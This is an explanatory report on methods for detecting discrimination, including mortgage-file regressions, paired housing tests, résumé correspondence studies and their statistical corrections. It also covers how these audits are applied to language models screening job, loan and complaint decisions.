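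Browne and Tootell used invented figures to show that lenders can hold minority applicants to a higher standard without the minority borrowers they approve defaulting less often. This answered the most persistent objection, which was that foreclosure rates were similar in minority and white neighbourhoods, when a higher standard should have led to fewer defaults among minority borrowers. Suppose lenders accept white applicants with up to a 5% risk of default but minority applicants only up to 4%. If fewer minority applicants are very safe, the approved minority borrowers can still default slightly more often on average, at 2.4% against 2.3%. The average includes the safest borrowers, but the discrimination in this example affects only applicants near the cut-off.

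On balance, the study is good evidence that race affected mortgage decisions in Boston in 1990, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect. The pattern appeared at both large and small lenders, so a single lender probably doesn't explain it. The study doesn't show which lenders discriminated or how their staff did it.

### The Decatur Federal case

The US government brought its first case of this kind against a mortgage lender in September 1992, a month before the Boston study came out. The complaint, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Decatur Federal Savings and Loan Association*, accused a large Atlanta lender of applying stricter standards to black applicants and of making exceptions for white applicants that it did not make for black ones. The denial rates were far apart:

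| Year | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 43% | 14% |
| 1989 | 38% | 9% |
| 1990 | 26% | 10% |

These are raw rates, and the Boston results show how much of such a gap qualifications can explain. The complaint asserts that neither chance nor qualifications could account for the difference, but it contains no regression or other supporting calculation. No court tested the claim. Decatur denied discriminating and settled to avoid the cost of litigation, agreeing to pay $1 million to 48 rejected black applicants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1992).

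The government also used evidence about where Decatur looked for business. Of roughly 24,300 applications between 1985 and 1990, only about 1,420 came from black applicants. The complaint says Decatur drew its official lending area to exclude more than 76% of the black population of Fulton County, largely by following railway lines that had historically separated black and white neighbourhoods. No analysis of loan files would have detected this exclusion, because people who never applied had no file.

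According to the announcement filed with the settlement, *United States of America v. Decatur Federal Savings and Loan Association* (1992), Decatur would hire an independent organisation to send black and white testers posing as customers. The case also set a precedent, and the Justice Department had brought nine more lending suits by 1996, when GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed its work. Browne and Tootell credit the Boston study with prompting federal agencies to change how they examined lenders, though they were not neutral judges of its influence.

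### Searching the text for coded references

Regressions and file comparisons can show that someone treated groups differently, but to find the mark, an auditor has to read what people wrote. The FDIC procedures give the example of a lender who says "It's too risky to lend north of 110th Street". If the area north of the street is mostly black and the area south is mostly white, examiners may treat the remark as a coded reference to race. They can work this out from a map, without an informant, because the code relies on a fact about the city.

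Reading every document is impractical when there are millions. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, tried a keyword search on property appraisals. The appraisal forms state that race is not an appraisal factor, but they have free-text boxes where appraisers describe the neighbourhood. FHFA's *Reducing Valuation Bias by Addressing Appraiser and Property Valuation Commentary* (2021) reports that the search found thousands of possible references to race among the millions of appraisals that arrive each year. Staff read them and found that many were false positives.

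Other comments referred to race openly. One appraiser wrote that a town had a "Black race population above state average", and another described a "White-Flight Red-Zone". FHFA concluded that the appraisers thought such details mattered to the value of the home. That conclusion is probably too strong for some of its examples, such as a list of racial percentages to two decimal places, which an appraiser could have pasted from a reference work without thinking about it. The agency also cited early figures from Freddie Mac showing that 12.5% of homes in black neighbourhoods were appraised below the agreed price, compared with 7.4% in white neighbourhoods, but it did not link those low appraisals to the comments.

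A keyword search finds only words that somebody already suspects. One appraiser summed up an area's history of immigration as "one spicy neighborhood". The search probably caught this because the same passage mentioned ethnic groups, since "spicy" is an unlikely word to put on a list. If the appraiser had written only "spicy", the search would have missed it. Reviewers can count false positives by reading the flagged documents, but they can estimate the misses only by reading a sample of the unflagged ones, and even then they have to recognise the code. A search of Interplace's job orders for "white" or "Japanese" would have missed the code "Talk to Mary", and a text search could not have found the black dots at Persona.

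An auditor who knows which group each document concerns does not need to start with a list of suspected code words. The auditor can count every word and look for those that are more frequent in one group's files. Among 10,000 words with no connection to race, about 500 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold or a fresh set of documents to weed out false leads. A more powerful version of this method is to train a reader to predict the group from the whole text rather than from single words.

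### Applying this to a model's logs

Many companies that use language models log the model's inputs and outputs. Unlike loan files, these logs let an auditor rerun the decision. The auditor can take an application from the log, change the applicant's nationality and run the model on both versions. Everything else in the application stays the same, including qualifications mentioned only in a cover letter. This removes most of the omitted-variable problem that occupied the Boston researchers and their critics for years.

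The rerun has to use the same version of the model and reproduce everything the model originally received, including the developer's instructions and any documents the system looked up. Because the output is usually somewhat random, one run of each version of the input isn't enough. If an applicant starts with a 50% chance of denial and nationality doubles the odds, about 140 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. If the applicant starts with a 1% chance, the same test takes about 2,500 runs of each. This is a good reason to focus on marginal cases, as the examiners do, and to use the logs to find them.

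Coaching also complicates such tests. Suppose a model interviews loan applicants and asks some of them helpful follow-up questions, as the lender in the FDIC's example helped one couple and not the other. An auditor who changes the nationality only at the final decision leaves one group's extra help in the earlier conversation. To test the whole process, the auditor has to restart from the first message, and someone has to supply the answers the applicant would have given to different questions.

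Reruns also test only the cases that the auditor chooses to alter. To learn whether groups fared differently in actual use, the auditor has to analyse the logs as they are, and most of the earlier difficulties apply again. The logs may not record which group each person belongs to. Bank examiners have this problem with consumer loans, because lenders generally don't record race. The FDIC procedures let examiners use a Hispanic or Asian surname as a stand-in, on the reasoning that the lender would have drawn the same conclusion from the name. This reasoning applies fairly well to a model that is given the name, but not to one that infers the group from something else, such as a dialect.

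Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 80% of the people an auditor labels as Hispanic are Hispanic, and so are 10% of the people labelled as non-Hispanic. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions, a true gap of 8 points will appear as 8 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 5.6 points.

Choosing the comparison group is harder. People from different groups may ask a chatbot for different things, and their relevant qualifications may be scattered through pages of conversation, so the auditor has to decide which cases count as similar and turn that judgment into variables. Anything left out can bias the result, as it could in Boston. Some logs may contain no similar cases. Without the random label flips in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, nationality and cash flow would have matched perfectly, and no regression on the records could have separated their effects. An auditor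 with access to the model could still have separated them by changing only one of the two.

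## What do paired tests and correspondence studies measure?

Loan files may leave out facts that matter when comparing applicants. Paired tests and correspondence studies reduce this problem because the auditor supplies the applicants, in person or on paper, and chooses their qualifications.

### A housing test from start to finish

Scholars and community groups began running paired tests on American housing in the 1950s. Oh and Yinger (2015) describe how the tests are run today in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets*. Researchers recruit testers who can play a typical home seeker and have no unusual traits that might affect how an agent treats them. The testers learn a script, in which they usually ask about an advertised home and then about what else is available.

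In some studies, trainers tell testers only that the research is about how agents market housing. In the national studies of 1989 and 2000, trainers told testers the real purpose, because people of different races trained together and would have guessed it. Knowing the purpose also prepared testers for hostility. During the 1989 study, one agent saw a black tester get out of a car, jumped into another car and drove off.

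The researchers then pick an advertised home at random and match two testers for it. They give both testers invented incomes and households that qualify them for the home. In the national studies, the minority tester always had a slightly higher income, so an agent could not easily cite income as the reason for worse treatment. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order, and make the same enquiry. They don't speak to each other during the test. Each fills in a form recording which homes the agent mentioned and showed, on what terms, and how the agent behaved. A manager checks each form with the tester, and the researchers compare the two forms.

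*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes a rental test in which the white tester arrived first and asked for a two-bedroom apartment. The agent showed the tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment and provided application information for both. Two hours later, the Hispanic tester was told at the same office that nothing was available. This may well have been discrimination, but other customers could have taken both apartments in those two hours, and the two testers' forms alone can't rule that out.

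### Why one unequal pair proves little

Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests, each with a different agent. Ten agents always favour the white tester. The other 90 don't care about race, but luck still affects whom they help, because an apartment may be rented between visits or the agent may be in a hurry.

| Agents | Favoured the white tester | Favoured the black tester | Treated both alike |
|---|---|---|---|
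| 10 who discriminate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 who do not | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| All 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The gross measure of discrimination is the share of tests that favoured the white tester, here 30%. The net measure subtracts the share that favoured the black tester, which leaves 10%. In this example the net measure is exactly right, because luck helped both testers equally often.

The auditor sees only the bottom row, and so can't tell which ten of the 30 agents discriminated. A pair picked at random from those 30 has a one in three chance of reflecting discrimination. Even the full set of 100 is weak evidence, because luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 20% of the time. With 1,000 tests, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 300 to 200 about once in 100,000 times.

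The net measure can also be too low. Suppose that 15 agents always favour white testers and five always favour black testers, perhaps because they steer white customers away from homes in mostly black neighbourhoods. If, by chance, 15 of the other 80 tests favour the white tester, 15 favour the black tester and 50 favour neither, the totals are again 30, 20 and 50. The net measure is still 10%, although 15 agents discriminated against black testers.

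Researchers can measure luck directly by sending a third tester of the same race as one of the others, since race can't explain a difference in how two white testers are treated. Pitingolo and Ross (2015) report in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* that a pilot of such tests found no sign that the net measure understated discrimination. The pilot covered only two sites, so it provides modest support for the net measure.

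### The 2012 housing study

Turner and colleagues ran the fourth national housing study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). It consisted of 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 of them for rentals and 3,209 for sales, according to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Agents rarely refused to meet minority testers, and nearly always told them about at least one home. But they mentioned and showed fewer homes to most minority groups than to equally qualified white testers:

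| Testers | Fewer homes mentioned | Fewer homes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Hispanic renters | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Asian renters | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Black buyers | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% | 18.8% |

For Hispanic buyers, the differences were not statistically significant.

Chance seems to affect the real figures about as much as the invented ones. Oh and Yinger report that, across all kinds of treatment, rental agents favoured the white tester in 28.4% of tests and the black tester in 19.6%, a net difference of 8.8 points. In sales tests the figures were 40.7% and 30.9%, a net difference of 9.8 points. An auditor who reported only the gross figures would have made discrimination look three or four times as common as the net figures suggest.

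Open refusals used to be much more common. In 30% of rental tests in the 1977 study, agents told only the white tester that the advertised home was available, and the net difference was 19 points. By 2012 the gross figure had fallen to 5% and the net figure to zero. A renter who is told that nothing is available might become suspicious, but one who is told about four apartments can't know that another customer was told about five.

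Turner and colleagues think their results probably understate discrimination in the housing market as a whole. All their testers were clearly qualified, and other research suggests that agents discriminate more against marginally qualified customers, as bank examiners have found with loans. The tests also stop before the application stage because, as HUD explains, testers can't legally put false information on a rental or loan application. They therefore don't measure how agents judge applications.

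Pitingolo and Ross examined three more specific ways such studies might miss discrimination. The first was that agents might recognise a tester's race over the phone and refuse an appointment. But Turner and colleagues had tracked appointments and found only one significant gap, of 2.4 percentage points, for black buyers. Another was that discrimination in opposite directions might cancel out in the net measure, as in the example with 15 agents and five. Pitingolo and Ross concluded that steering was far too rare to explain the large differences between gross and net figures.

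They also considered whether discriminatory agents might avoid the big listing sites from which researchers draw their samples. When they reweighted the tests to match where homes had become available, the results barely changed. But reweighting can't account for landlords who don't advertise widely. In the 2000 study, a small sample of homes from neighbourhood-level advertisements showed substantially more unequal treatment of black buyers, though not of black renters. So this objection is only partly answered, and the main reason to think the tests understate discrimination is that they leave out some customers and stages.

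Turner and colleagues also checked whether agents were likely to recognise each tester's race. They had coders guess it from the tester's name and voice, and separately from name, voice and photograph. Agents generally treated minority testers whose race was easy to identify worse than those who could pass for white. This supports the view that race caused the gap. It also means the average includes some tests in which the agent may not have noticed the tester's race.

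### Tests of staffing agencies

The same method works on staffing agencies, the kind of business that used "Talk to Mary". Cohn (2024), in *ERC Employment Testing Investigation Exposes Potential Discrimination at Staffing Agencies*, describes tests in Houston and Nashville by the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation. The centre paired a black tester with a Latino or Latina tester of the same sex to test for racial discrimination, and a man with a woman of the same race or ethnicity to test for sex discrimination. The two testers visited an agency about 15 minutes apart, gave similar qualifications and preferences, and secretly recorded what staff said.

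At one Houston agency, an employee told one man there were no jobs but told the other about work unloading trucks and phoned him two days later to offer it. Another agency offered a Latina tester an interview for a packaging job and called her five times within two days. That agency did not mention any available jobs to the black tester in the pair during her visit and did not contact her for a month.

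In Houston, the centre found potential discrimination or job segregation by race at five of the ten agencies it tested, and by sex at nine of eleven. In Nashville, where it tested only for race, it found this at three of ten. "Potential" is the right word because Cohn counts agencies rather than pairs, so the figures don't give a net measure or show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Sometimes it isn't clear which tester did better. One agency told a black man about a job at $13 an hour and a Latino man about one at $15. The $15 job involved heavy lifting and a back brace that he would have to buy himself, and the agency followed up only with the black tester. The agency treated the two men differently, but an auditor would have to decide how to weigh pay against physical strain before recording which man it favored.

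These testers posed as workers, so they encountered an agency's real orders, coded or not, but saw only the effect of those orders. The settlement with Area Temps instead required someone to pose as a client who wanted workers of a particular group, which can show whether an agency will accept a discriminatory order.

### When the testers themselves differ

Researchers can't assign race to testers at random, though they can assign a tester an income. Two people matched for age, height and dress may still differ in charm or confidence, and a small difference could decide who gets the job when everything else is equal. Testers who know the purpose of the study may also act in ways that produce the result they expect.

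*Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) breaks down the results of three early hiring studies by pair of testers. In Denver, one pair applied for 18 jobs, and employers chose only the white tester five times and never chose only the black tester. Another pair applied for 53 jobs, and employers chose only the black tester ten times and never chose only the white tester. Employers' attitudes to race are unlikely to have differed that much between pairs, so the testers' own qualities probably affected the results.

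Heckman, an economist, concluded that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in these data. That seems too strong for Washington, where employers chose only the white tester in 46 of 241 tests and only the black tester in 14. The white tester did better in all five Washington pairs. If chance were equally likely to favour either tester and the tests were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in 24,000 times. Heckman could still reply that something other than luck or discrimination explains the split, and the more technical version of his objection applies even to studies without testers.

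### Assigning the attribute at random

A correspondence study sends out résumés instead of testers. The researcher assigns the names at random, so the same résumé sometimes goes out under a white-sounding name and sometimes under a black-sounding one. With enough applications, the two groups of résumés will be alike on average in everything except the names. It is also much cheaper than using testers, which allows larger samples, but it measures only the employer's first response.

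A correspondence study doesn't require pairs. The researcher can send each landlord a single email under a randomly chosen name, which makes the landlord less likely to notice the study, and then compare average response rates between names. This gives a net measure but no gross one, since no landlord has received emails under both names.

The best-known study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They looked for distinctive names in Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively black in the records, because many people didn't recognise them as black names. They then sent 4,870 résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers, usually four to each job. Two of the four were stronger, and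 they gave black-sounding names to one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. At those rates, an applicant with a white-sounding name would need to send about ten applications to get one callback, while an applicant with a black-sounding name would need to send about 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. The gap was no smaller at companies that described themselves as equal opportunity employers.

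Most employers showed no difference, mainly because 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Of the 220 that produced at least one, 111 favoured white names, 46 favoured black names and 63 treated both equally. These figures have the same problem as the table of 100 tests. They are good evidence that employers in general favoured white names, but four résumés aren't enough to show whether a particular employer did.

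### Finding the firms that discriminate

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a study to identify individual firms that discriminate. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. At each company, they aimed to cover 125 entry-level jobs, all in different counties, and to send each job eight applications in pairs. One application in each pair had a distinctively black name. The researchers also randomly varied sex, age and other characteristics.

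Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with black names. After adjusting for other characteristics, Kline and colleagues put the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for black names. In the earlier study, the gap was 3.2 points, or 50% of the contact rate for black names. Much of the difference between 9% and 50% comes from the overall contact rate, which was nearly three times as high in the later study. Another study, reanalysed in *Audits as Evidence* (2019), sent applications from new college graduates to 2,305 job listings and found a gap of 2.6 points.

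Discrimination varied widely between firms. Kline and colleagues estimate that the worst fifth were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against black names, using a method that should keep false alarms to about one in twenty of the firms it flags, so they expect at least 22 of the 23 to be correct. The other 85 may also have discriminated, since the data were consistent with every firm favouring white names at least slightly.

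The results for sex show how an average can hide discrimination. Overall, companies contacted men and women at nearly the same rate, which in a smaller study would have looked like equal treatment. But some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so most of the differences cancelled out in the market-wide average. These gaps varied more between firms than the racial gaps did. Even with such a large study, the researchers could reliably identify only one firm that discriminated by sex, a clothing retailer that favoured women.

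### Do the names also signal class?

A name is a proxy for race, but it may carry other information too. If employers think that someone called Lakisha comes from a poorer family than someone called Emily, the gap could partly reflect class prejudice.

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were responding to the social class a name suggested, using the average education of mothers who had given their children each name. They found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. They had also assigned addresses at random. If employers had been worried about the class of applicants with black-sounding names, an address in a richer neighbourhood might have helped those applicants more than the others. Such an address did help applicants, but it helped those with black-sounding names no more than the rest.

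Kline and colleagues tested whether contact rates differed among first names of the same race and sex, and found no more variation than chance could explain. This is evidence against the idea that a few unusual names caused the gap, but it can't rule out a class stereotype that employers attach to all distinctively black names. Race was probably the main thing the names conveyed, though perhaps not the only thing. The results are also weaker evidence about how employers treat black applicants whose names don't reveal their race.

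### How equal standards can produce a gap

In 1993 Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection. Suppose an employer judges each applicant by *x*, the quality of the résumé, plus *u*, everything about the applicant that the résumé doesn't show. The employer calls if *x* + *u* is at least 0. Suppose also that *u* averages zero for both black and white applicants but varies more among black applicants. Heckman's 1998 illustration used a variance of 2.25 for black applicants and 1 for white ones, which means standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. If *u* follows a bell curve, the callback rates are:

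| Résumé quality (*x*) | White applicants | Black applicants, same standard | Black applicants, higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 36.9% | 30.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% |

An applicant with a weak résumé needs unusual hidden strengths to reach the threshold, and these are more common in the group whose hidden qualities vary more. An applicant with a strong résumé falls below the threshold only because of a serious hidden weakness, which is also more common in that group. A researcher who sent out only strong résumés would find a gap of 9.3 points against black applicants, even though the employer applied the same standard to everyone.

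The opposite can also happen, as in the last column, where black applicants must reach 0.25 instead of 0. A researcher who happened to use résumés of quality −0.5 would find identical callback rates and might wrongly conclude that the employer treated both groups equally.

This objection is easy to overstate. In a correspondence study, the applicants don't exist, so the employer can only be responding to beliefs about how black and white applicants vary. If changing the name changes the callback rate, the decision depends on the name, whatever the reason. The objection does undermine the further inference that employers hold one group to a higher standard, or that real applicants would face a similar gap. The more worrying case for an auditor is a study that finds no gap because unequal standards cancelled out at the one level of quality the researcher tried.

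### Neumark's correction

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed that researchers can separate the two effects if they send résumés of different quality. If hidden qualities vary more in one group, a better résumé will make less difference to that group's callback rate. The callback probabilities are

White: Φ(β*x* − *c*)

Black: Φ((β*x* + γ − *c*) / σ)

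where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, β is how much employers value résumé quality, and *c* is the threshold. The standard deviation of the hidden qualities is 1 for white applicants and σ for black applicants. The researcher wants to know γ, which is negative if employers mark black applicants down.

The last column of the table shows how this works. As *x* goes from −1 to 1, the white callback rate rises from 15.9% to 84.1%, a move of 2 units on the bell curve, from −1 to 1. The black rate rises from 20.2% to 69.1%, a move of 1.33 units, from −0.83 to 0.5. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives σ = 1.5. At *x* = 0, the black rate is 43.4%, which corresponds to −0.167 on the bell curve. Multiplying −0.167 by 1.5 gives γ = −0.25, the extra hurdle in the example.

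The method depends on employers valuing a better résumé equally in both groups. If they give black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, the correction will wrongly count this as a difference in hidden variation. Neumark partly checks for this by comparing the effects of several qualifications. If hidden variation is the only reason these effects differ between the groups, they should all differ by the same proportion.

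Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit the method because their study used stronger and weaker résumés. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black names. In Neumark's main analysis, the callback rate before correction was 3.0 percentage points lower for black names. He estimated that marking down alone would have lowered it by between 5.4 and 8.6 points, but that greater hidden variation among black applicants offset part of the effect. The original study may therefore have understated unequal standards. But these estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, and the data don't clearly show that hidden variation differed between the groups.

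Other studies have held up less well. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination*, applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, changed sign or were no longer statistically significant. Some of this may reflect the correction's lower precision, since an estimate can lose significance without getting smaller. Still, these results are a good reason to vary the quality of the applications in any new study.

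### What both methods leave out

Neither method can identify the mark that carried an attribute. If testers had visited Interplace, they might have found that the agency offered white applicants better jobs, but they would not have seen "Talk to Mary" on the job order. A dot on a form or a phone call between colleagues could have produced the same result. Kline and colleagues note that their own study doesn't reveal the policies or practices behind the gaps. They suggest that regulators could use such results to decide which firms to investigate. Investigators could then look for the mark in those firms' records.

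Both methods also test only the attributes the researcher chose in advance. Kline and colleagues could detect discrimination by race, sex and age because they varied these across their applications. Researchers can add more attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so even 83,643 applications would give only about 82 per combination. An employer who treated all the tested groups equally but secretly rejected former union members would have looked fair, because the researchers did not vary union membership.

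## What do the same tests find when run on language models?

An auditor can run a correspondence study on a language model by writing an application, making a copy with a different name or stated race, and giving the model each version separately. If one model summarises applications and another uses the summaries to make decisions, the auditor changes the name or stated race in the original application and compares the final decisions, so the test includes any effect of the summary's wording.

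Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design that Kline and colleagues had used on large American companies. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model.

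GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white name, and in 443 only the black name. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Gao and colleagues checked it with McNemar's test, which uses only the unequal pairs:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

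If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a serious explanation.

### Separating the name from chance

Gao and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable token every time and removes most of the variation between runs. But a company may use a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs.

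Suppose a model screens 1,000 CVs. On 900 of them it always gives the same answer, whatever the name. The other 100 are borderline, and the model accepts these 60% of the time under a white name and 40% of the time under a black one. The auditor first runs every CV twice under the same name, to measure chance, and then once under each name. On average, the results would be:

| Runs compared | Yes, then no | No, then yes | Total that differ |
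|---|---|---|---|
| Same name both times | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| White name, then black name | 36 | 16 | 52 |

For a borderline CV, the chance of a yes under the white name and a no under the black name is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Changing the name barely raises the total, from 48 to 52. But the reruns split evenly, while the changed names split 36 to 16, a net gap of 20 CVs in 1,000, or 2 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven slightly less than once in 100 times. An auditor who looked only at the total could miss this gap. More runs of each CV would show that the whole gap comes from the borderline cases.

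Real models can be noisier than this. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, seven times each, with nothing changed between runs. In a typical run, about 30% of the candidates with the best average scores missed Luna's top five, and 18% missed Sol's. The researchers then added a name or a line stating sex, ethnicity or origin. Depending on the addition, 24.5% to 50% of shortlisted candidates fell out of Luna's top five, and 3.7% to 14.8% fell out of Sol's.

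An auditor who ran each version only once could easily have mistaken this reshuffling for discrimination. Neither model's scores or rankings shifted significantly for any group, but this is only weak evidence of fairness, because so much noise could also hide a small bias.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, reported average bias and arbitrary variation separately. He used models to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided what remedy each complainant should get. Complaints written in older, better-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but the share awarded money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions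 about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact that mattered, but the disagreements persisted among those that passed a check for this. Arbitrary variation was therefore a greater risk to a complainant than average bias.

### Why do many models favour groups that employers penalise?

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the audit by Gao and colleagues that favoured white names. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. But only one of the models was from 2023, and developers change many things between releases, so we can't tell from these results what caused the reversal.

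Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, came closer to identifying a cause by comparing models before and after one stage of training. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and respect human norms, a stage called alignment. Developers publish both versions of some models, and the 29 models Wang and colleagues tested included ten such pairs.

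Wang and colleagues asked each model to choose between two candidates 70,800 times, 400 for each of 177 occupations. The candidates had different qualifications, and each CV stated the person's sex, race and whether they reported a disability. A regression, much like those used on loan files, separated the effects of these attributes from those of qualifications. The 20 aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. In the earlier studies of human employers that they used for comparison, black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more.

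The changes they report for the ten matched pairs imply roughly these figures:

| Candidates compared | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women chosen 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black and white | Black candidates chosen 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled and non-disabled | Disabled candidates chosen 3% less often | 8% less often |

This is good evidence that alignment increased the effect of all three attributes. It is less clear that alignment increased the models' sensitivity to race and sex in particular, because before alignment they barely responded to qualifications either. Alignment multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5, the advantages for women and black candidates by about 5, and the disability penalty by 2.5. Relative to qualifications, then, race and sex gained some weight and disability lost some. But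 a disabled candidate competing against someone equally qualified still faces a larger penalty than before alignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fared worst because alignment data contain few examples that advocate equality for disabled people. They could inspect the training data of only one model family, Olmo-3. In its safety training data, such examples were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation in one model family's data can't establish it.

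A preference for black applicants still makes the decision depend on race. An auditor who tested only for harm to minorities could miss it.

### Why else do results differ?

Not every recent audit finds a preference. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. They changed only the names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They made 36 comparisons and found no significant effect in any of them after correcting for that number. In hiring, acceptance differed between black and white names by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points.

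Gao and colleagues had found a 1.04-point preference for black names in one of the same models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The two studies used different prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic applications for each kind of decision. If few of the 12 were borderline, changing the name would rarely have changed the model's answer.

The apparent direction of bias can also depend on which outcome an auditor measures. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended lower pay for the women. In Cook and Kazinnik's *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a Mistral model quoted black men with credit scores below 600 higher interest rates than white men with the same scores. Yet at low scores it was also more confident about approving the black men's loans. The prompt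 included little more than the man's race, his credit score, and the fact that he had walked into a bank. A real loan file contains much more information, as do the 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026).

Results also depend on how the auditor signals the attribute. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave the older model GPT-4o a range of requests, such as loan and visa applications. Stating that the person was African-American rather than European-American raised the estimated odds of a yes by about 39%, while using a typical name raised them by about 17%. Stating that the person was a woman raised the odds by 11%, but a woman's name had almost no effect. Names may be a weaker signal, or alignment may have taught models to react to explicit labels.

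Sometimes the bias is in whether the model makes a judgement at all. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust another participant's report about the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. A model could decline to judge the participant by rating their reliability at 50%, which makes the report worthless. In the most extreme case, a model declined for 46% of participants described as black and 9% of those described as white. When the models did make a judgement, they trusted black participants slightly more.

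Suppose a model declines to judge people at those rates and gives everyone it does judge a reliability of 70%. If each declined case counts as 50%, the average is 60.8% for black participants (0.54 × 70 + 0.46 × 50) and 68.2% for white ones. An auditor who dropped the declined cases, as many do, would get 70% for both groups.

Realistic detail can bring out a bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. A strict quota probably pushes more candidates close to the cut-off, where a small preference can decide the outcome.

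### Changing the dialect instead of the name

In the matched-guise method, developed by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues in 1960, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. A 1999 study by Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh used the method to expose housing discrimination. One person phoned the same landlords in three dialects of American English and got fewer appointments in mostly white areas when using African American or Chicano English. Using one speaker for every call removes the differences between testers that worried Heckman.

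Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied the method to language models. They gave each model texts in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and texts in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the model associated with the writer. Some comparisons used texts with the same meaning, while others used texts on different subjects, which is more realistic but makes it harder to attribute the results to dialect alone.

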